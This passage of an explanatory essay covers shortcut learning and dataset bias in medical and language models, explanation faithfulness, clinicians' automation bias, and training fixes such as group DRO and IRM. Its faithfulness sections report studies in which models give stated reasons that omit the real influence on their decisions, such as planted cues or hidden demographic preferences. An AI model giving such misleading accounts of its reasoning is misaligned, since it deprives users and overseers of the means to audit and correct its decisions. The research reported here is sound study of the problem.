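Accuracy, consistency and agreement can't prove that an explanation is faithful. Networks trained on the same lopsided collection of COVID-19 X-rays could be accurate on held-out images, repeat their answers exactly and agree with each other, all because they had learned the same shortcut. But the study doesn't show that these signs should count against an explanation. Other medical evidence of this kind is scarce. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), a review, found only one clinical study that used deletion to test faithfulness, and that study used multiple-choice questions.

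### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a decision without further checks. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation, which we can illustrate by finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle. If the short sides are 5 and 12 cm, the long side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm.

- Each step must matter to the answer. If the long side were 14 cm, the perimeter should change.
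- The answer must come from the stated steps. If the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model silently copies the 32, its geometry is not the real reason.
- The explanation must include every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal calculation.
- The reasoning must be sound by the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law.

The fourth condition is questionable. If a model rejected a loan because of the applicant's postcode and said so, the reasoning might be unsound, but the explanation would be what an auditor needed. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reason incorrectly and still explain itself faithfully, yet they call all four conditions necessary.

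They also show that the question has practical consequences. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% of them relied on it as a true account of what the model had calculated. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the cue test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network does many calculations at once, so any short account in words has to leave some out. They ran the cue test on three small models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed in every setting. They then examined the failures in three ways.

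Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so some of the reasoning that failed the cue test did affect the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava then generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of several responses would mention the cue. For the model Gemma-3-4B and a professor's opinion, this chance rose to almost 90% with 16 responses. They take the rise as a sign that single explanations are often incomplete. But if each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a user who read only one would miss the professor's influence 87% of the time. With two other kinds of cue, generating more responses hardly raised the small models' chance of mentioning the cue.

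Finally, they measured how much of a cue's effect passes through the reasoning text. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 10% without the cue. The researchers still leave the cue out but insert the reasoning the model wrote when the cue was present, and the probability rises to 30%. The text alone has added 20 points, even if it never mentions the cue. They found this effect for the professor's opinion in all three models and on all three sets of questions.

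This is good evidence that a chain of thought can affect the answer and is not always written to justify a decision already made. It doesn't show that a reader can learn the real reason from the chain of thought. The reader sees an argument for B and can't tell that the model made it because a professor favoured B. In terms of the four conditions, the reasoning matters to the answer, but the explanation is incomplete because it omits the hidden influence a reader may be looking for.

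The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful, and they recommend combining it with other tests. Barez and colleagues still consider chain of thought useful for communication and monitoring.

### Predicting the next decision

Another way to judge an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. Other language models saw the decision on the first case and predicted the decision on the second, with and without the explanation. The score is:

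(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, they would provide 6 of the 20 possible points and score 30%. Actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had made the same decision, so they probably contained some information that an outsider could not work out.

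However, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight, and its stated reason was the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### Patterns learned in training

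The cue test measures dataset bias only indirectly. A model can refer to a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, because the cue is in the prompt, but a pattern learned in training exists only in the model's parameters, and nothing in the prompt identifies it as a reason. A model that can mention the professor's opinion may still be unable to report that its training data linked certain names with certain jobs.

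In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that nobody had planted. A language model read some job, loan or university applications and suggested details that might affect a decision. The researchers then made pairs of applications that differed in one such detail and gave them to seven models. They reported a detail if it shifted decisions significantly but the models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

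In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and their explanations usually didn't mention this. Two models were more likely to approve loan applications written in a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. For two versions of one application with identical finances, its explanations described the applicant's debts as too high in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

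These results are closer to dataset bias than the cue test results are, but they don't show where the preferences came from. The preferences could reflect the original training text or later training meant to counter prejudice. The edited applications may also have differed in more than the intended detail, though the researchers discarded 42% of the suggested details to reduce this problem.

Researchers can know exactly what a model has learned if they teach it a pattern themselves. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary shoppers. Each shopper had random weights for five attributes, such as the ceiling height of a flat, and the training data contained the choices but not the weights. The researchers then asked the models how much each attribute mattered.

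The weights that the models reported correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The same models without this training scored close to zero, so common sense can't explain the result. The comparison matters because *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that apparent self-knowledge in another type of experiment could come from clues in the input. After the models practiced reporting the weights for half the shoppers, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75.

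A model can also use a pattern before it can report it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open-weight models and tested a 32-billion-parameter model at two points in its training. At the first point, its choices already matched the shoppers' preferences well (0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). By the second, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models from the same family learned to choose equally well but never learned to report their preferences accurately.

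Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can report a preference only if the preference is stored early enough in its layers for the parts that produce words to use it. In support of this, a smaller model gave much more accurate reports when they trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers.

In both studies, the researchers knew which five attributes mattered and asked about each by name. With real dataset bias, often nobody knows what to ask about. Even if a model can report how much weight it gives to ceiling height, its answers won't necessarily mention that it has assumed the user is American or that the year is still 2023.

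## Would people avoid these mistakes, and do they catch them?

If a language model can't report that it has assumed the wrong year or country, a person has to notice. People have an advantage because they know a lot about why things happen that isn't in any dataset. For example, the doctors on the pneumonia project could explain the asthma rule because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. It is less clear how often people use such knowledge, or whether they still use it after a computer has suggested an answer.

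### X-rays without lungs

*Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) compared neural networks with a doctor on chest X-rays that had the most important part, the lungs, blacked out. The researchers trained the networks to detect five conditions in images from PadChest, a public collection. They trained some on whole X-rays and others on X-rays with the lungs blacked out, either along their outline or with a rectangle that covered much of the picture.

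The networks trained on images with the rectangle still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. A network trained on whole X-rays had an AUC of 0.86 for fluid around the lungs when the lungs were hidden, but 0.47 when it was shown only the lungs. Some of that difference may be legitimate, since the fluid collects around the lungs and cropping closely to their outline could remove it. The results with the rectangle are better evidence that the networks were using something irrelevant.

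The researchers then gave 75 images to a radiology resident with five years' experience. The images with hidden lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and he found two. One of these was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

The comparison was uneven because some of the networks had trained on thousands of X-rays without lungs, while the resident had practised on ten images. He was also the only doctor tested, and he had trouble with some complete images because nobody had told him whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from the front or the back. The study therefore doesn't show that doctors are more accurate than networks, but it does suggest that the networks used clues a doctor would not. Those clues were of little use on X-rays from the NIH collection, where the networks trained on images without lungs had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63.

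### Questions that people find easy

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for simple questions that the best current models get wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 sets of four closely related questions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer each of the four questions in a set correctly four times, they succeeded on 85.8% of the sets on average.

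The test doesn't show that people are more reliable than the models. Four people tried one question from each set, and 90.8% of their answers were right, which is lower than the top models' score on a single try. People had scored 80.3% before the researchers removed every question that more than one of the four got wrong. The selection also worked against the models, since the researchers included a question only if at least one model had failed it.

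The people were not asked to answer repeatedly, so there is no human measurement to compare with the models' 85.8%. If people's mistakes were random, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real people are probably more consistent than that, because someone who can count the mugs once can usually do it again.

The test is better evidence that people and models make different mistakes. People did worst on questions about mathematics and following procedures (76%) and best on questions about pictures (84%). The order was reversed for the models, which scored 98% on mathematics and procedures and 83% on pictures. The two groups answered different selections of questions, so only the order of their scores can be compared. Across 19 narrower categories, the accuracy of people and models had a correlation of −0.64, so the categories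 that were harder for people tended to be easier for models.

Some of the models' mistakes seem to come from their training data. In 8% of wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. People do this too. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

### People also learn from a time and a place

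A doctor's experience comes from patients at particular hospitals in particular years. A doctor who has spent a decade on wards where a third of the X-rays show pneumonia will reasonably suspect it whenever an X-ray shows a cloudy patch, and may keep doing so after moving to a clinic where pneumonia is rare. The doctor at least knows about the move and can ask how common pneumonia is at the new clinic.

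People often fail to make such corrections. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) collects evidence that people give recent events more weight than older ones, see correlations that don't exist, and can't consider more than three or four relationships at a time. Expertise only partly protects against such errors. Prejudicial publicity about a case affects judges much as it affects jurors, and *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* cites studies in which misleading information swayed experienced physicians. In that paper's own experiments, ChatGPT was slightly more accurate than junior residents even without misleading information.

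People and networks can share a shortcut. Doctors look for glaucoma, an eye disease, by comparing the size of the optic disc with the size of the hollow at its centre. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease, but Sourget's team found that it affected their networks' answers. They also cite earlier evidence that doctors too may mistake large healthy discs for diseased ones and miss the disease in small ones.

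### Do critics hold machines to a double standard?

People can't reliably say why they decided something either. Zerilli and colleagues point out that a loan officer may like an applicant within seconds because of the applicant's clothes, and then give respectable reasons for the decision without knowing that the clothes mattered. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents afterwards for a justification, and nobody asks the judge to describe the brain activity behind the decision.

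Zerilli and colleagues conclude that it is usually unfair to demand more from a machine than from a person. They want machine decisions explained with the kind of reasons people give, such as how much each factor counted or what would have changed the result. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that anyone who did no more than 10% of their driving at night could get the cheapest price. They worry that stricter demands would keep accurate systems out of medicine and the courts. They want closer checks on both people and machines when the stakes are higher. They also accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

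The psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object less to opaque decisions by humans than by AI because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. Writing for the British Psychological Society, Emma Young (2022) describes their explanation.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that some explanations have to cover the machine's design. Their example is a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people after its software pushed the nose down. In terms of reasons, the software did this because its data indicated that the plane was pointing too high. That explanation is true but omits the fault engineers needed to fix, the software's heavy reliance on a single sensor. Because engineers can inspect and redesign software in a way that nobody can with a judge's brain, Günther and Kasirzadeh think people bear more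 responsibility for how a machine decides.

Their argument also applies to ordinary reasons. An auditor can check the insurer's statement about night driving by changing that one figure and running the model again. Nobody can have a judge rehear a case with one fact changed and no memory of the first hearing. It still makes sense to ask for this test when a machine makes the decision.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that people may be as opaque as AI systems but denies that their opacity is equally dangerous. Human brains work in broadly similar ways and change slowly, so their mistakes are familiar. AI systems learn from very different data, for different purposes, and change fast. An opaque system might discriminate in ways nobody looks for because nobody has seen them before.

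This is a strong reply in the case of dataset bias. Hospitals know that tired doctors miss things and can plan for it. They had no reason to check whether anyone was using the metal token in the corner of an X-ray to diagnose pneumonia. However, Hill may overstate how much AI systems differ from one another. In one of Kelly and colleagues' sets of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of 18 models from three companies failed the same question, while all the models together made few mistakes on the other three questions.

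### Fewer mistakes or different mistakes

A model can make fewer mistakes than doctors and still be dangerous for some patients. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have asthma. The doctors misjudge 100 patients, including 10 with asthma. The model misjudges 60 patients, all of whom have asthma.

| Who decides | Mistakes among 100 asthmatics | Mistakes among 900 others | Total |
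|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Model | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Doctors for asthmatics, model for everyone else | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The model does better than the doctors overall, and dividing the work between them does better than either alone. But the hospital can divide the work this way only if it knows that the model is unreliable for asthmatics, and an opaque model doesn't show this.

Suppose instead that a doctor judges every case before seeing the model's answer. If their errors are independent, they will disagree about 148 patients, and the doctor will be right about only 54 of them. A doctor who overruled the model every time they disagreed would make 100 mistakes, more than the model would have made alone, so the doctor has to work out when to overrule it.

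Agreement between copies of the same model can also be misleading, because a second copy will normally repeat the first one's mistake. A second doctor may well catch another doctor's mistake, since they trained and worked in different places.

### Automation bias

In practice, the model's answer influences the doctor's judgement, although the example assumes the two are independent. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning.

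According to the review, the clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
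|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Correct suggestions probably helped, so the gap between the columns is larger than the harm caused by wrong ones. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, and radiologists might behave differently with a real product they had used for months.

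*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that automation bias is also stronger when it is difficult to confirm the computer's answer independently. People can tell a husky from a wolf by looking at a photograph, but a nurse who receives a sepsis alert for a patient with no symptoms yet can't confirm it by looking at the patient.

### When the model is biased on purpose

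*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice dataset bias and whether heatmaps help them do so. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

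Each participant was to see two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a biased model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas the model had used. The age-biased model's heatmaps could highlight thin bones instead of the lungs.

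Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed from that baseline, in percentage points, with the range in which the true change plausibly lies.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
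| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The harm from the biased model was about four times the benefit from the standard model. If these averages held in a hospital, the model would do more harm than good once its bias affected more than about one case in five, or about one in three with heatmaps.

Heatmaps recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost when using the biased model. This could easily be chance, since the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly harmful to a benefit of 7.2 points. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A busy doctor may not work out from a bright patch over a bone that the model is basing its prediction on the patient's age.

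### Doctors who consult chatbots

Later trials have used general language models, which give advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received correct suggestions, while the researchers inserted serious errors into some of the other group's suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower, despite their training and their freedom to ignore it.

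*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence of this kind comes from written cases. A trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, was more reassuring. The researchers tested whether a program could distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and it did about as well as guessing. They took this as compelling evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments.

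It is weaker evidence that the doctors would have caught a mistake. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions a doctor would, the notes would look alike even if some doctors had copied the chatbot. A trial has to include wrong advice to test how people respond to it.

### When review helps

Reviewers can also reject good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians gained almost nothing from access to these better answers, so telling reviewers to be more suspicious is not a general solution.

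Reviewers need to know which answers to suspect. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to flag them. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors inserted in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three other language models' ratings. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

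This is good evidence that warnings can help, although the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The test may also have been easy for the three models, because people had written the errors. Other language models are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself. If all four models had learned from records in which asthmatics rarely die of pneumonia, the light might well be green for advice to send an asthmatic with pneumonia home.

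A human reviewer is most useful when they know something the model and its checkers don't, such as why asthmatics survived or that a payment rule is about to change. That knowledge helps only if they can see that it is relevant to the decision. Many of the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study presumably knew that being 80 doesn't give a person pneumonia, but the screen showed them only a prediction and, at best, a coloured patch on an X-ray.

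## Can better data or training prevent the errors?

Reviewers miss many of a model's mistakes, so it would be better if the model made fewer. Developers can try to reduce the number by collecting different data or changing what training rewards.

### Pooling data from several hospitals

Pooling data from several hospitals to avoid relying on one can create a shortcut that no single hospital's data contained. Suppose hospital A has 1,000 X-rays, 200 of which show a disease, and hospital B has 1,000, 20 of which show it. A network trained on both sets can lower its average error by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from, as the one trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images did.

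Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often pooling data from different hospitals does harm. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as one hospital, and nine labels such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. For each label, they compared a network trained on one hospital with a network trained on two, and tested both on patients from both hospitals. They divided the test patients into four groups (with and without the condition, at each hospital) and scored each network by its accuracy on its worst group. Adding the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though half of the test groups came from that hospital.

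In 37 of the 47, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis one would guess correctly from the hospital alone and fell for the others, as one would expect if the network was using the hospital. More data almost always helped with enlarged hearts, which are easier to detect, but seldom helped with pneumonia.

Some of the harm may come from how the networks turned probabilities into yes-or-no answers. The median score for pneumonia was only 16%, probably because a network trained on data in which a disease is rare seldom gives it a probability above 50%. Adding a hospital where the disease is even rarer would make this worse, but a lower alert threshold might catch some of the missed cases.

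Developers can remove the link between hospital and disease by discarding negative X-rays until the disease is equally common in both sources. In the example above, hospital B would keep its 20 positive X-rays and only 80 of its 980 negative ones, losing 90% of its data. When Compton and colleagues tried this, balancing improved the score in 45 of the 47 comparisons where pooling had done harm, but the balanced network beat the one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of them. Where pooling had helped, balancing made the score worse in 26 of 61 comparisons. Balancing was most useful when the hospitals' disease rates were very different.

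A model built from many sources may still predict the wrong risks when it is used somewhere new. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that combined models from several healthcare databases and tested the result on a new one. Combining the models improved how well they ranked the new patients, but the predicted risks still did not match the true rates.

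### Recording how the data arose

Adding older records is risky if nobody knows what their labels meant. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, point out that COVID-19 had no standard diagnosis code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. Training data from all of 2020 would therefore have different labels for the same illness.

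A datasheet accompanies a dataset and explains who collected it, when, where, how and why. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's Ethical AI group, told Communications of the ACM that people had assembled datasets chaotically and left no way to trace problems to their source. She and her former colleagues want documentation at every stage. The same article notes that images of tuberculosis often come from poorer countries with older machines, so a model can learn to associate traces of those machines with the disease. If the datasheet listed the machines, a developer could see this danger before training.

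However, a datasheet doesn't change what a model learns, and people can't document a condition they haven't noticed. Zech's team didn't notice the inverted colours in Mount Sinai's archive until afterwards.

Developers who know about an unwanted link in the training data can add artificial examples that break it. Olga Russakovsky, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives the example of photographs in which people who wear hats usually wear sunglasses too. Artificial images of people wearing only one of them would help a model tell the two apart. Aleksander Madry of MIT sees relying on this approach as circular, because generating the examples takes a good model of the world, and people use machine learning when they don't have one.

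### Changing the goal of training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the examples. Reweighting gives each example its own weight, w:

(1/n) × [w₁ × loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + wₙ × loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Developers who know where they will use a model can weight each kind of case by its share of cases there divided by its share of the training data. For example, if people over 80 make up 10% of the training data and 30% of a new hospital's patients, each person over 80 in the training data gets a weight of three. This can correct for covariate shift, but not if the right answer for a given input has changed or if some kinds of patient are missing from the training data. Developers can also weight the data so that every group counts equally, regardless of its size.

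Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

largest of (average loss in group 1, average loss in group 2, …)

In practice, the program learns from all the groups at each step but increases the weight of those with high losses.

The following invented example shows how the goal affects the choice of model. In 90% of the training photographs, the background fits the animal, as with a cow on grass. The other 10% are exceptions, such as a cow on a beach. For simplicity, the table uses error rates instead of losses, with the lowest figure for each goal in bold.

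| What the model relies on | Errors on usual photographs | Errors on exceptions | Ordinary average | Average with equal weights | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly background | 2% | 30% | **4.8%** | 16% | 30% |
| Background and outline | 5% | 14% | 5.9% | **9.5%** | 14% |
| Mostly outline | 8% | 12% | 8.4% | 10% | **12%** |

Ordinary training would choose the first model, equal weights the second, and group DRO the third. The third model's error rate can't exceed 12%, however common the exceptions become, as long as its error rate within each group stays the same. But if the new photographs have the same mix as the old ones, the third model makes 75% more mistakes than the first.

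Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a predictor that works in the same way in several environments, such as hospitals, countries or years. It splits the model into a part that calculates features from the input, φ, and a final layer, w, that turns them into an answer. It then minimises:

loss in environment 1 + loss in environment 2 + …

on the condition that w is the best possible final layer for φ in every environment. Suppose 95% of cows stand on grass in one country and 60% in another. The best weight for grass then differs between the countries, so a model that uses grass doesn't meet the condition, while one that uses only the outline can. If 95% of cows stood on grass in both countries, IRM would have no reason to reject grass.

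These methods need different information:

| Method | What developers need | Must they know the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting to match a new place | Inputs from that place, but not outcomes | No, but the right answer for each input must be the same there |
| Equal group weights or group DRO | A group label for each training example | Usually, because the shortcut defines the groups |
| IRM | Data from several environments, labelled by source | No, but its link to the answer must vary between the environments |

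### Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven collections of images. Each collection covered several settings, such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks and tested each on a setting left out of its training. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, while the specialised methods IRM and group DRO averaged 66.0% and 65.5%. The best specialised method averaged 67.2%, hardly better than ordinary training.

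They suspect that ordinary training did so well because they used a larger network than most earlier studies, tuned it carefully, and randomly cropped and recoloured the training images. Recolouring makes colour a less reliable clue, so it can remove a shortcut based on colour without changing the goal of training.

Specialised methods also have settings, such as how strictly to enforce IRM's condition. Developers usually choose the settings that score best on held-out data, but those data contain the shortcut too, so a model that uses the shortcut may score best. One of the collections consists of coloured digits, and the link between colour and the answer changes from one environment to another. With settings chosen in the usual way, IRM was 51.8% accurate on these digits and ordinary training was 52.0%. When the researchers chose the settings with data from the test environment, IRM reached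 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could therefore reduce reliance on colour, but developers needed data from the new environment to choose settings that worked.

Later work has mostly supported the 2020 result. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of ordinary training a persistent puzzle and cites a 2025 experiment in which better-tuned ordinary training beat all the recent specialised methods on the same benchmark.

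Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, tested newer methods for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that the specialised methods offered only marginal improvements. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging for one of these methods, MOOSA, which gives the network extra training exercises, such as predicting one kind of input from another. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of models trained on data from the test setting itself.

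| Task | Ordinary training | MOOSA | Trained on the test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in an unfamiliar kitchen | 59.8% | 63.8% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon characters | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative opinions in a new dataset | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

When the models learned from several settings, MOOSA's average accuracy was 1 to 8 percentage points higher than ordinary training's for every dataset and combination of inputs. Other methods were less consistent. The one that did best in the kitchens (with video and sound) did worse than ordinary training on the motors.

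The gap between the last two columns is usually larger than MOOSA's improvement. So when developers know where they will use a model, collecting labelled examples there may help more than a new training method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly say that the easiest way to classify cartoons in practice would be to collect and label a few.

### Correcting a network that already uses a shortcut

The settings in those comparisons differed in many ways at once. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) tested five methods of correcting networks that relied on one strong shortcut. In most of its tests, the network had learned from only 800 images, with eight in each rare group. For example, most photographs of smiling people had a bold watermark, and those with a faint one formed a rare group.

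The table averages results across nine tests, which used two versions each of four datasets and one version of a fifth. The first score is the average of a network's accuracy on each group, and the second is its accuracy on the group where it did worst. The methods that need group labels had the correct ones.

| Method | What it does | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 64.7% | 22.3% |
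| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Minimises the worst group's loss | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the pattern of internal activity linked to the shortcut | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises the network for responding to that pattern | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) | Adds edited images that break the link | 84.1% | 63.4% |

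CFKD edits an image until the network changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed. If the network now labels a photograph of an unsmiling person "smiling" only because the edit made a watermark bolder, CFKD adds the edited photograph to the training data with the label "not smiling". The method doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut in advance, but the teacher must be able to recognise the right answer without relying on that shortcut.

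There is reason for some caution about CFKD's lead, because Bender helped to invent the method. The teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. A hospital with such data could have trained its own model on them instead. The tests also put two of the rival methods at a disadvantage. Developers normally use group DRO from the start of training, not as a later repair, and deep feature reweighting works best with images that the network hasn't already learned from.

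CFKD also failed one test, in which the shortcut was the tint that different hospitals gave to images of tissue. Average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, but accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find out why.

All the other methods need labels that show which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels with a program that sorts images by the similarity of their heatmaps. Even with human help, this gave usable labels in only five of the nine tests. In one of the others, the program grouped the tissue images by a black bar that crossed some of them. The researchers had not planted the bar, but it appeared in only one class, so it could also have been a shortcut.

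### Choosing predictors from a diagram

People often know why a pattern in the data may not last, and Butler and colleagues propose using this knowledge before training. Developers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, mark what may differ between places, and choose predictors that those differences don't affect.

One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. It could use a biological marker of Alzheimer's disease and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms. The diagram contains these arrows:

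- nerve damage → severe dementia
- nerve damage → biological marker
- nerve damage → donepezil prescription
- clinic's prescribing policy → donepezil prescription

If a clinic prescribes the drug late, a prescription is a sign that severe dementia is close, but it is much less alarming if the clinic prescribes early. The developers would therefore leave the drug out of the model and keep the marker. This would probably make the model less accurate at the clinic that prescribes late, so if policies differ only slightly, it may be better to keep both.

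A diagram can also show when reweighting will work. In another of Butler and colleagues' examples, asthma appears to protect people from heart failure because of how a hospital admits patients. Suppose that, among 1,000 people, 10% have severe heart failure and 10% have severe asthma, and that the two are unrelated. The hospital admits everyone with either condition and one in ten of the rest:

| | Severe heart failure | No severe heart failure | Share of admitted patients with severe heart failure |
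|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 10 people, all admitted | 90 people, all admitted | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| No asthma | 90 people, all admitted | 810 people, 81 admitted | 90 of 171, or 53% |

Each patient's weight is 1 divided by the chance that the hospital admits someone like them. The 81 patients with neither condition then count ten times each, and the share in the bottom row returns to 90 out of 900, or 10%. But the hospital's own records don't show that it admits only one in ten such people, so developers also need data on those it turned away.

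Reweighting could not have corrected the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, because every asthmatic in them had received the extra care. The same pattern can need a different remedy depending on its cause, and a developer with the wrong causal diagram may choose the wrong remedy.

Butler and colleagues acknowledge that diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. If clinics also measured the biological marker with different equipment, the dementia diagram would be missing an arrow, and the supposedly stable predictor might fail as well. Their examples illustrate the reasoning but don't test whether it produces better models. Ploddi and colleagues found only 18 papers on building clinical models that work in new places, by any method, and called for comparisons on real data. Diagrams are also easier to use with tables, where a developer can delete the column for donepezil,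 than with images, where no single pixel corresponds to the hospital.

### What large-scale pretraining can fix

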